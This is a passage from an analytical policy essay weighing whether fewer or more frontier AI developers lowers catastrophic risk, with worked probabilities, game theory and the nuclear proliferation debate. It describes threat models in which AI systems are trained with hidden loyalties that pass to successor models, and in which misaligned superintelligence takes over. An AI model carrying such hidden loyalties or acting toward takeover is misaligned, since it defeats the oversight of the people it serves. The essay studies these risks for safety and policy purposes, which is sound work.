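A single national project could provoke the race it was supposed to end. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the American version as a compound in the desert, easy to see by satellite and open to attack. China would have reason to interfere, because the project might either succeed and leave China at America's mercy or fail and lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond with sabotage, starting with spying and hacking and perhaps escalating to strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might create the competitor its supporters fear.

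Defenders of centralisation can reply that two national projects are still fewer than ten companies. If ten companies each had an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. Two projects would produce the same total if each had a risk of about 23%. On these assumptions, centralising reduces the total risk unless it makes each project more than four times as dangerous as a company is now. That is a wide margin, but states that saw the contest as a matter of survival might exceed it, especially if they were willing to accept the double-digit risks that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

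An international project would meet the objection more directly by including the likely rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and liken it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one. It would prevent a race only if both the United States and China joined and each was confident that the other was not secretly running a second project.

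## The case that more developers are safer

People who want more frontier developers worry mainly about who will control the technology. If only one company or government had advanced AI, everyone else would have to trust it and could do little if it abused that trust. Supporters of a larger field also expect developers to catch one another's mistakes, and they think defenders need the same tools as attackers. In a similar dispute among political scientists about nuclear weapons, Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states could mean fewer wars.

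These arguments do not all support the same policy. Preventing a coup requires several developers of roughly equal strength. Better scrutiny might require only one developer and a hundred outside auditors. Helping defenders depends on who can use a model, regardless of who trained it.

### Seizing power with AI

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and any of these people can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. They describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

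A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even against the law. Once these systems control enough weapons and government offices, the leader can order them to cancel an election or arrest opponents, and people could no longer prevent this by refusing to take part.

A coup could also start inside an AI developer. A chief executive or a few engineers could train a model that is secretly loyal to them but appears to serve its users. Because AI systems help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. The government and the army could then adopt the systems without knowing about the loyalty, and the conspirators could wait to act until the systems were in enough important places.

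Or the leaders of a project that is far ahead could keep its best systems for themselves. They would have thousands of copies working on strategy, hacking, weapons design and political manipulation, and their opponents would have nothing comparable.

A rival of similar strength makes it harder to give AI models secret loyalties or to hoard the best ones. The rival's engineers have the skill to examine a suspicious model and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition for customers pushes both companies to sell their best models. The rival's systems can also help defend the government. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that governments avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

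Competition does much less to stop a head of state from seizing power. A president who controls military purchasing can demand obedient systems from five companies as easily as from one, and if four refuse, the fifth may be enough. Only laws about whom military AI obeys, and courts and legislatures able to enforce them, address that danger directly. Having more developers also means more groups of insiders who might try to seize power, although each group would face stronger opposition.

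*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a slower concentration of power that needs no conspiracy. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they fear falling behind. That advantage helps the companies absorb much of the rest of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and they then become entangled with the security services. Eventually a few firms, mainly in the United States and China, could cut off a country's access to AI, with effects like those of a national strike. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, presents this as an unlikely extreme and sees competition policy as a critical defence.

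He notes that this process depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leading companies. Another part of his scenario doesn't depend on that difficulty. If machines can do the work and the fighting, their owners no longer need everyone else and lose a strong reason to put up with democracy or pay for public education. Twenty competing AI companies would not restore workers' bargaining power, and might erode it faster by making AI cheaper.

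### One Western project or several

The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson. They consider how merging all Western projects into one would affect racing, theft and the concentration of power. China would have its own developers either way.

A single project would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think the safety gain could be modest, because regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, and because competition sometimes improves safety. For example, a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals.

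It is unclear whether a merger would intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China could centralise too, and a large official project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

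The effect of centralising on model theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could expect the government's best protection. But some weaknesses grow with the total number of employees and buildings, regardless of how many organisations they belong to, and a single project would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

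Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer independent organisations would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best models. It would also be closer to the White House, since a president has limited time and can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could require the project to let other companies sell its models and ban it from lobbying, but a later government could drop those rules. Forethought has seen no plan that explains what would make a project respect its limits once it had enormous power.

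Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", though they are very uncertain. They could be wrong if only a single project can keep its models secure, if regulators fail to restrain the companies, or if China lacks the chips to speed up in response.

Their conclusion also depends on how likely they think it is that AI itself takes over. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, below 10%. Suppose that centralising would cut the risk of takeover by a tenth and raise the risk of permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If the takeover risk starts at 8%, centralising removes 0.8 percentage points of takeover risk and adds 3 points of dictatorship risk. If it starts at 50%, centralising removes 5 points, which outweighs the added 3 if the two outcomes are equally bad.

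Forethought suggests an arrangement between one project and several. A central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would keep the riskiest training in one place while giving customers a choice of supplier. But the central project would still have each model first, and a secret loyalty planted in a model there would pass to every company that adapted it.

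### Rivals, customers and outside researchers

A developer's own staff may miss a flaw because they all think alike or because they have a product to ship. Suppose each team of testers has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If the teams work independently, three of them will all miss it 34% of the time, and ten will all miss it only 3% of the time. The benefit shrinks quickly if the teams share blind spots. If no team can find two-fifths of flaws and each team finds half of the rest, a single team still has a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, but ten teams will all miss it 40% of the time.

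These teams can be auditors, academics or government testers rather than a rival developer's staff, as long as the developer gives them access to its systems. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that too few of them get it, since universities have little access to the leading systems that their own research made possible. He writes that "safety is error correction", and that correction needs many people who are free to challenge the experts.

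His example from 2026 is a policy that let Anthropic's AI silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Outsiders did correct a frontier developer, but they did it by complaining in public, which they could have done even if Anthropic had been the only developer. However, a company with no competitors might have found it easier to ignore them.

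Konwinski wants a publicly and philanthropically funded research commons with frontier-scale compute. He accepts that it would have less money than the largest companies. It would therefore add at most one frontier developer, though one open to many more people. Konwinski co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, and he backs start-ups and open research through a venture fund and an institute, so he stands to gain when outsiders can work with the best models.

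He cites aviation as a field that became safe through open criticism. Aviation did become safe that way, but two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build most of the world's large airliners. Investigators publish the causes of crashes and regulators make the whole industry act on them, which matters more to safety than the number of manufacturers. Openness also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for problems. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in public code for about two years before two teams separately reported it in 2014.

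Customers can also press a developer to be safer if they can switch to a competitor. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that companies choosing between two equally capable models will prefer the safer one, and suggests that some executives are already slower to adopt xAI's Grok than ChatGPT for this reason. He says the market needs a real choice of models and buyers who understand the risks. He thinks the choice is still poor, with OpenAI holding about 60% of the consumer market. Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and has posts at the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, which generally favour light regulation.

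His main historical example weakens his argument. He blames the Western Union monopoly for high American telegraph prices in the 1880s, when ten words cost 38 cents, compared with 25 cents for twenty words in England. But the British service was also a monopoly, run by the Post Office after the government nationalised the telegraph companies in 1870. The comparison suggests that a public monopoly can charge less than a private one, but it provides little evidence about the effects of competition.

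A more basic problem is that customers pay for their own safety and mostly ignore everyone else's. A bank will leave a supplier whose model leaks client data, but it has no commercial reason to leave one whose model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Competition should therefore make AI more reliable for its buyers but do much less to prevent catastrophes that mostly harm others. Frazier concedes that more frontier companies may make loss of control and the theft of model weights more likely, but he thinks the stagnation that comes with concentration is worse because he regards it as certain.

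### Whether one failure is enough

The accident formula used in the case for fewer developers treats any single failure as a catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable for an engineered virus, which nobody can recall once it is released. The assumption may be too pessimistic for a swarm of AI agents that starts breaking into computers, if other developers' systems can find the swarm and shut it down.

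Suppose that each developer has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its systems, and that any failures happen at the same time. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under three assumptions about what the remaining developers can contain. If there is only one developer, nobody else can contain its failure, so the chance is 5% under all three assumptions.

| Developers | They can contain nothing | They can contain one failure but not two | They can contain the failures if they outnumber them |
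|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 37% | 7% | 0.003% |

If the other developers can contain exactly one failure, five developers are safer than one, but nine are more dangerous. Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth, and the answer probably differs between kinds of accident.

Similar training methods weaken this argument badly. If there is a 2.5% chance that a shared flaw makes every developer's systems fail, the total risk cannot fall below 2.5% however many developers there are. But shared flaws also mean that each extra developer adds less risk, so it would be inconsistent to count ten companies as ten separate dangers but dismiss them as safeguards because they are alike.

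To contain a failed system, the healthy ones must also be about as capable as it is and act before it does its damage. Nine developers a year behind the leader might be no help at all.

Different designs also help if today's way of building AI turns out to be unsafe, because someone has to be working on an alternative. Frazier worries that regulators tend to treat new risks as worse than familiar ones, and so protect established methods from safer new ones. Konwinski hopes that researchers with less money will find approaches that the large companies overlook. Both points favour variety, which more developers don't necessarily bring, since ten companies training similar models on similar data add very little of it.

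### Wider access for defenders

An attacker needs only one capable model and one badly protected target, while the defenders include thousands of hospitals, water companies and small firms. If only a few large organisations are allowed to use the best AI, the rest must defend against new kinds of attack with older tools. Hadshar and Davidson argue more broadly that companies competing for customers sell better systems sooner and more cheaply, which gives the developers less power over the rest of the world.

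Whether wide access helps on balance depends on how much it helps defenders compared with attackers. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 hospitals have a serious security hole and attackers succeed against 5% of those 100, five hospitals get hacked. If everyone then gets better AI and the hospitals fix 90 of the holes, ten remain vulnerable. If the attackers' success rate rises to 30%, three hospitals get hacked, so wide access has helped. At 50%, five get hacked, as before, and above 50% wide access has done harm.

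In software, defenders have a decent chance of beating attackers because a single patch can protect millions of machines. The best reply to the argument is that attackers probably have the advantage in biology, as *Superintelligence Strategy* argues, since people can't be patched the way software can.

Governments could also widen access without adding developers. One company could serve every hospital in the world, or give defenders a new model some months before the public gets it, but only if it were willing to. A sole developer that found cryptographic weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could keep them to itself or tell only one intelligence agency, and the rest of the world might never know that its encryption was unsafe. Such weaknesses are much harder to keep secret when a second company can make similar discoveries.

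### Companies in one country and rival states

Adding another American company is very different from adding a developer in another country. A government can inspect all the companies in its country, impose the same rules on them and punish them for dangerous behaviour, so they can compete to some extent without an uncontrolled race. But the government can also take them all over. Having several American companies therefore protects Americans better against a power grab by any one company than against one by the American government.

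They protect other countries even less. In November 2026 the three leading developers were all American, so the US government could in principle have cut a foreign country off from all of them with one decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough jump in AI capability, the first project to build AGI would in effect become the government of the world. More American companies would make it less likely that a private firm ended up in that position, but they would do little for the Chinese or the Europeans if the winner answered to the US government. To protect them, there would have to be developers in more countries.

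States have no government above them, so nobody can make all of them follow the same safety rules. Racing and mistrust may cancel out whatever they gain by checking one another's power, and the nuclear debate is about this tradeoff.

### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons was better than either no spread or a rapid one. He reasoned that states have to provide for their own security, and that many wars start because leaders expect an easy victory, as Britain and France did when they blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s. Nuclear weapons make this kind of mistake difficult. An attacker can see the danger without comparing the two armies in detail, because even a few surviving warheads would destroy more than any conquest could gain.

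This reasoning requires states to have a secure second strike, which Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, defines as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state with that ability doesn't need extra territory as a buffer, which also removes a common motive for war. Waltz expected new nuclear states to feel the same constraints as the old ones, and pointed out that earlier fears about a nuclear-armed China had proved unfounded.

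Scott Sagan replied in a book the two men wrote together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (second edition, 2003). He accepted that no sane leader wants a nuclear war. But he argued that the armed forces that look after the weapons, like other large organisations, follow routines, pursue their own interests and hide their mistakes. He thought they would often fail to do what deterrence requires: refrain from attacking a rival before it has finished its bomb, build forces that can survive an attack, and prevent accidental or unauthorised launches.

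His best evidence comes from the United States, which had more money and firmer civilian control than most new nuclear states would have. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a scheduled test flight. Nobody had considered how that might look to the Soviet Union. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation, and someone later altered the evidence to keep it from investigators. On 28 October, air defence staff heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had loaded a tape that simulated an attack.

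Extra safeguards can create new dangers too. The air force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack or a broken cable. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed and one had gone off, the explosion would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both too complex to understand and too fast to interrupt. Backups make such systems even more complex. Having one company's AI monitor another's could create new dangers in the same way.

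Sagan expected new nuclear states to be less safe than the United States. They would have less money for safety devices, and their secret programmes would escape outside criticism. Many would share a border with their enemy and have only minutes to judge a warning. Some would let junior commanders fire without orders, and some would suffer coups or civil wars. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal sent a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across the country, partly to show that the weapons programme was succeeding.

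Waltz answered that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a 1% annual risk of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 would still have left a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (2017), Cimbala also doubts that the Cold War is a good guide to a world with several regional nuclear rivalries at once.

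### Where AI differs from the bomb

Deterrence can stop a government from choosing to attack, but not from losing control of an AI system by mistake. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that a misaligned American artificial superintelligence (ASI) could disempower both the United States and China. Having more well-armed states that fear retaliation offers no protection against that. On this point, Sagan's side of the debate applies to AI much better than Waltz's.

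Nuclear weapons also keep their value in a way that AI may not. An old missile can still destroy a city after the enemy has built a better one. Waltz contrasted missiles with battleships, because the guns on Britain's *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete. AI systems that have to compete with each other are more like battleships. IAPS expects that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, so a country with last year's model might be unable to deter anyone.

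A large enough lead could even undo nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a state with sole access to superintelligence might find ways to disarm its rivals. If so, that is a strong reason to want more than one country at the frontier. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a substitute for Waltz's balance. Under it, states deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Such threats may restrain a government that is trying to take over the world, but they do nothing to prevent an accident in a project that no rival thought worth attacking.

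Waltz's conclusion depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, so that states had time to learn caution. By his count, seven states acquired them in 35 years. On one index of AI models, the number of developers above a fixed score rose from two to six within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Anyone can also copy published model weights, unlike a warhead.

Waltz thought a world of several great powers would be more prone to miscalculation than a world of two. He credited the long peace of the Cold War partly to there being only two, each of which always knew who its enemy was. Nuclear weapons could spread without upsetting that arrangement, because a bomb alone did not make a small country a great power. If advanced AI brings economic and military strength as well, each new country at the frontier might become a great power, and by Waltz's reasoning two such countries would be safer than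 ten.

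## The case that leads and rules matter more than the number

A company that is a year ahead of nine rivals can slow down for months and still be first. A company that is level with its only rival can't slow down without falling behind. Ten developers under a strict law may also be safer than two under none. People who reason this way think governments should worry less about the number of developers.

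### Spending a lead on safety

A developer with a twelve-month lead can spend up to twelve months on safety work before a rival overtakes it. Nobody knows how much a month of safety work reduces risk, but suppose a developer has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe and each month of safety work removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. Twelve months would lower the risk to 11%, and three months would lower it to 17%. If the developer does not use its lead for safety work, the risk stays at 20% however long the lead is.

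The usable time can be longer or shorter than the measured lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. But the lead disappears if a rival can steal the finished model, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a state's hackers. Slowing down while improving security might therefore leave the United States further ahead.

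The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would save most of the lead time for the later stages of automated AI research, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety work. Since developers can't see their rivals' unreleased models, a nervous leader will probably use much less time than it has.

### Defenders of a national lead

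Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, shape the rules for it. Its chief executive, Amodei, wants to use some of that lead to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China, but accepts that the size of their lead limits how far they can slow down.

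President Trump values the American lead in AI but does not want to use it to slow down. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to address the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he put the lead at a year or more, perhaps a year and a half, and said the country would not slow down (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Other estimates are lower. Kyle Chan, for example, told a House committee in April that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind.

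If Trump's figure is right, the United States could slow down more than most people think without losing its lead, so the lead is a poor reason for refusing to slow down at all. His position makes more sense if the danger is small, and he said that people were warning about "things that won't happen". It also makes more sense if the main danger is China winning. But if American companies might lose control of their own systems, being first doesn't protect anyone unless they use the time to make those systems safer.

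Compute may also be a better measure of the lead than months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, for Forethought) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, compute supplies both the researchers and the experiments, so a country with more of it could slow down for a while and still move faster later. On this view, the United States may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar tenfold advantage and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that is read as lost speed, 2% is about a week a year. A full pause would slow the United States far more, but most of the people who want one want China to pause too.

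Parrack considers several ways the compute argument could fail. One is that export controls might stop working. Another is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't, in which case the number of American developers matters. If America has nine times as much compute as China but five companies share it equally, each company has only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Using some of those chips to serve customers or run other kinds of software would reduce each company's advantage further.

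It's also uncertain whether companies will give up a lead voluntarily. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses that the risks depend heavily on how developers build AI. He says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though this is a company's account of its own conduct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place, which weakens the argument that a careful developer has to be in front.

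### More developers usually mean a shorter lead

The main reply to this argument is that the size of the lead depends partly on the number of developers. If each of n developers has a capability score drawn at random from 0 to m, with every score equally likely, the scores divide the range into n + 1 pieces. By symmetry, each piece has an average length of m/(n + 1). The gap between first and second place is one of these pieces, so the expected lead falls by half, from m/3 to m/6, when the number of developers rises from two to five.

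If the range from 0 to m represents twelve months of progress, the leader can expect to be four months ahead with two developers, two months ahead with five and just over one month ahead with ten. In the earlier illustration, where each month of work removes a twentieth of the risk, going from two developers to five would raise the leader's risk from 16% to 18%. The number of developers matters here, but less than whether the leader uses its lead to do that work.

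The result depends on the distribution of scores. With an exponential distribution, in which very high scores are rare but there is no upper limit, the expected gap between first and second is the same for ten developers as for two. Most real newcomers also start well behind the leader rather than at a random position, and adding ten developers who are a year behind would not change the gap between first and second.

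Which gap matters also depends on whom the rules bind. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were within three months of each other, so whichever was ahead could not have slowed down for long without losing first place. But a law binding every American company would stop them from overtaking one another, and the gap that mattered would be the longer one between the United States and China. A common rule can therefore give the leading companies time to slow down even when they are almost level.

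### A cap on each company's risk

Two developers are enough to start a race, as OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT before Anthropic's chatbot suggests. A common rule could relieve the pressure to rush, however many developers there are, if none of them could gain by breaking it.

The AI Futures Project describes several kinds of rule that the US government could impose. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. A second rule would let companies keep working on new models if they used at least, say, 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research. They would have to publish that research, so a company that used the safety allocation to make models more capable would supply all the compute but share the benefit with competitors. A third rule would let companies use only older AI models for their own AI research, perhaps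 ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule limits risk directly, through what it calls a safety-case regime. A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to operate. Under this regime, the government would require several independent assessors to examine each company, with the same access as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk of the company causing an existential catastrophe over some future period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and forbid companies from exceeding a cap, such as 1% a month. Companies could choose how to stay below the cap, for example by slowing down or by switching to a less efficient but safer design.

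In the AI Futures Project's worked example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period. The safety-case regime reduces that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about these numbers and offers them only as an example. Gan (2026) uses the same figures in an economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, but describes them as judgments rather than estimates.

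The example has three companies, each with an average risk of roughly 1% a month. If their risks are independent, the total reaches 40% in about 17 months, almost exactly as long as the dangerous period lasts when companies work at full speed. But the regime is meant to slow companies down, and if the dangerous period lasted 30 months, each company's risk would have to average less than 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

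The number of companies matters as well, because the cap applies to each of them separately. Keeping the 17 months and the assumption of independence gives the following totals:

| Companies | Total risk if each runs 1% a month | Monthly cap per company for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 40% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 57% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.15% |

A rule therefore makes a large field as safe as a small one only if it limits the total risk, for instance by dividing a fixed allowance of risk among the companies. Each new company would then shrink the others' allowances, giving them a good excuse to lobby against new entrants. Assessors would also have to distinguish a risk of 0.3% a month from one of 1%. METR, a non-profit that already examines companies with their consent, has published a report on frontier risks that contains no numerical risk estimates.

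Even a successful regime would leave a lot of danger. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% a month "enormously high", and notes that American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. Companies would also press assessors to find them safe, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute are harder to abuse because they are the same for everyone and easier to check, but they slow companies most at the earlier, less dangerous stages.

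A national rule also doesn't bind foreign developers. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down at home could gain at most a year or so unless China also regulated its companies, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. So a national rule is no substitute for a lead over foreign developers. Restraint by a single company is weaker still, and Gan's model suggests that it achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer.

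### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Sceptics doubt that rivals would keep to such a rule, and they often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Whether that describes AI depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be.

Take two sides that can each either build superintelligence or stop. Winning is worth 1, losing costs 1, and the outcome is worth 0 if neither builds. A catastrophe costs each side 9. If only one side builds, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first AI matters. One side's average payoffs are then:

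| What the two sides do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other stops | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| It stops, the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

At a 5% chance of catastrophe, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to build if the other builds. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have publicly put the chance of disaster at 10% or more.

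Gan describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh that supports the same view. In it, two firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to slow down together when they can hide their capabilities.

At a 20% risk, the table gives −2.6 for stopping alone and −1.8 for racing, because the rival builds its AI anyway and stopping only means losing the race. The table therefore doesn't support the stronger claim, made by some people, that anyone who takes the danger seriously should stop even if others continue. Stopping alone makes sense only if a second developer adds to the danger.

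Suppose the slower side's AI has the same chance of going wrong and can still cause a catastrophe after the winner has safely finished. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, stopping alone is then the better choice whenever the risk is above 11%. If the slower side's failure would be catastrophic only half the time, the threshold rises to 22%. If it would be catastrophic only one time in ten, stopping alone is not the better choice at any level of risk. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on how much danger each extra developer adds, which is also the disputed point in the accident argument for fewer developers.

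Whether to stop also depends on how bad losing would be. Someone who thinks defeat by a rival would be as bad as a catastrophe should never stop alone. They can still want both sides to stop, since nobody would lose, but they will need more assurance that the other side will do so. At a 20% risk, and assuming only the first AI matters, stopping is the better bet if the other side is more than 44% likely to stop too. If losing is nine times as bad, that threshold rises to 80%.

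Such assurance is harder to get with more parties. If nine rivals are each 90% likely to keep their word, independently of one another, the chance that all nine will do so is 39%. A government can help by punishing companies that break the rule. In the 5% case, a penalty worth slightly more than half the prize would remove the temptation to cheat when the other side keeps to the rule. No authority can impose such a penalty on the United States or China.

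The two sides may disagree about the danger. A government that puts the risk at 5% will build regardless of what its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20% would prefer that both stop, but it will also build if it expects the other to continue. One confident party can therefore keep more cautious ones racing, and a larger field is more likely to include a confident party.

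## What formal models predict when a competitor is added

In small mathematical models of an AI race, adding a competitor usually raises the chance of catastrophe, but the size of the increase varies widely, and under a few assumptions the risk falls. All the percentages below are calculated from assumed inputs rather than measured.

In the accident formula from the case for fewer developers, each developer's risk is fixed. In a race model, developers choose how much risk to take, and a newcomer matters because it changes what the others choose. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

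### A race that the highest score wins

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

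A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions, while teams' capabilities differ by up to μ. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on taking fewer precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

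If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se × ε/μ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). Enmity e and the number of teams n enter this formula only as a product, so halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

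If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it wins when all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The same comparison of gain and cost gives s = x/(en − e + 1). Stronger teams take less risk because they will probably win anyway, and taking risks would reduce the value of winning.

If every team's capability is public, only the top two teams matter. To overtake a leader with safety level s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up must set its own safety more than Δ lower, so its AI would be safe with a probability of at most s − Δ. If the runner-up values its own safe win at 1 and the leader's at 1 − e, letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The runner-up holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e.

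Safety can't exceed 1, which is why each formula for the overall risk has two parts:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] to that |

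The next table applies the formulas to a bitter race in which cutting corners helps a lot (μ = 1, e = 1) and to a milder one that depends mostly on skill (μ = 5, e = 0.5).

| Teams | Bitter race, nothing known | Bitter race, own or all capabilities known | Milder race, nothing known | Milder race, own capability known | Milder race, all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
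| 5 | 80% | 83% | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 0% | 17% | 38% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 50% | 55% | 58% |

In the bitter race, going from two teams to five raises the risk by 30 percentage points if teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and by 17 points if they know either their own or everyone's. When capabilities are public, the risk rises because adding teams shrinks the gap between first and second place, as described in the case for leads and rules.

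### Why five teams can be safer than two

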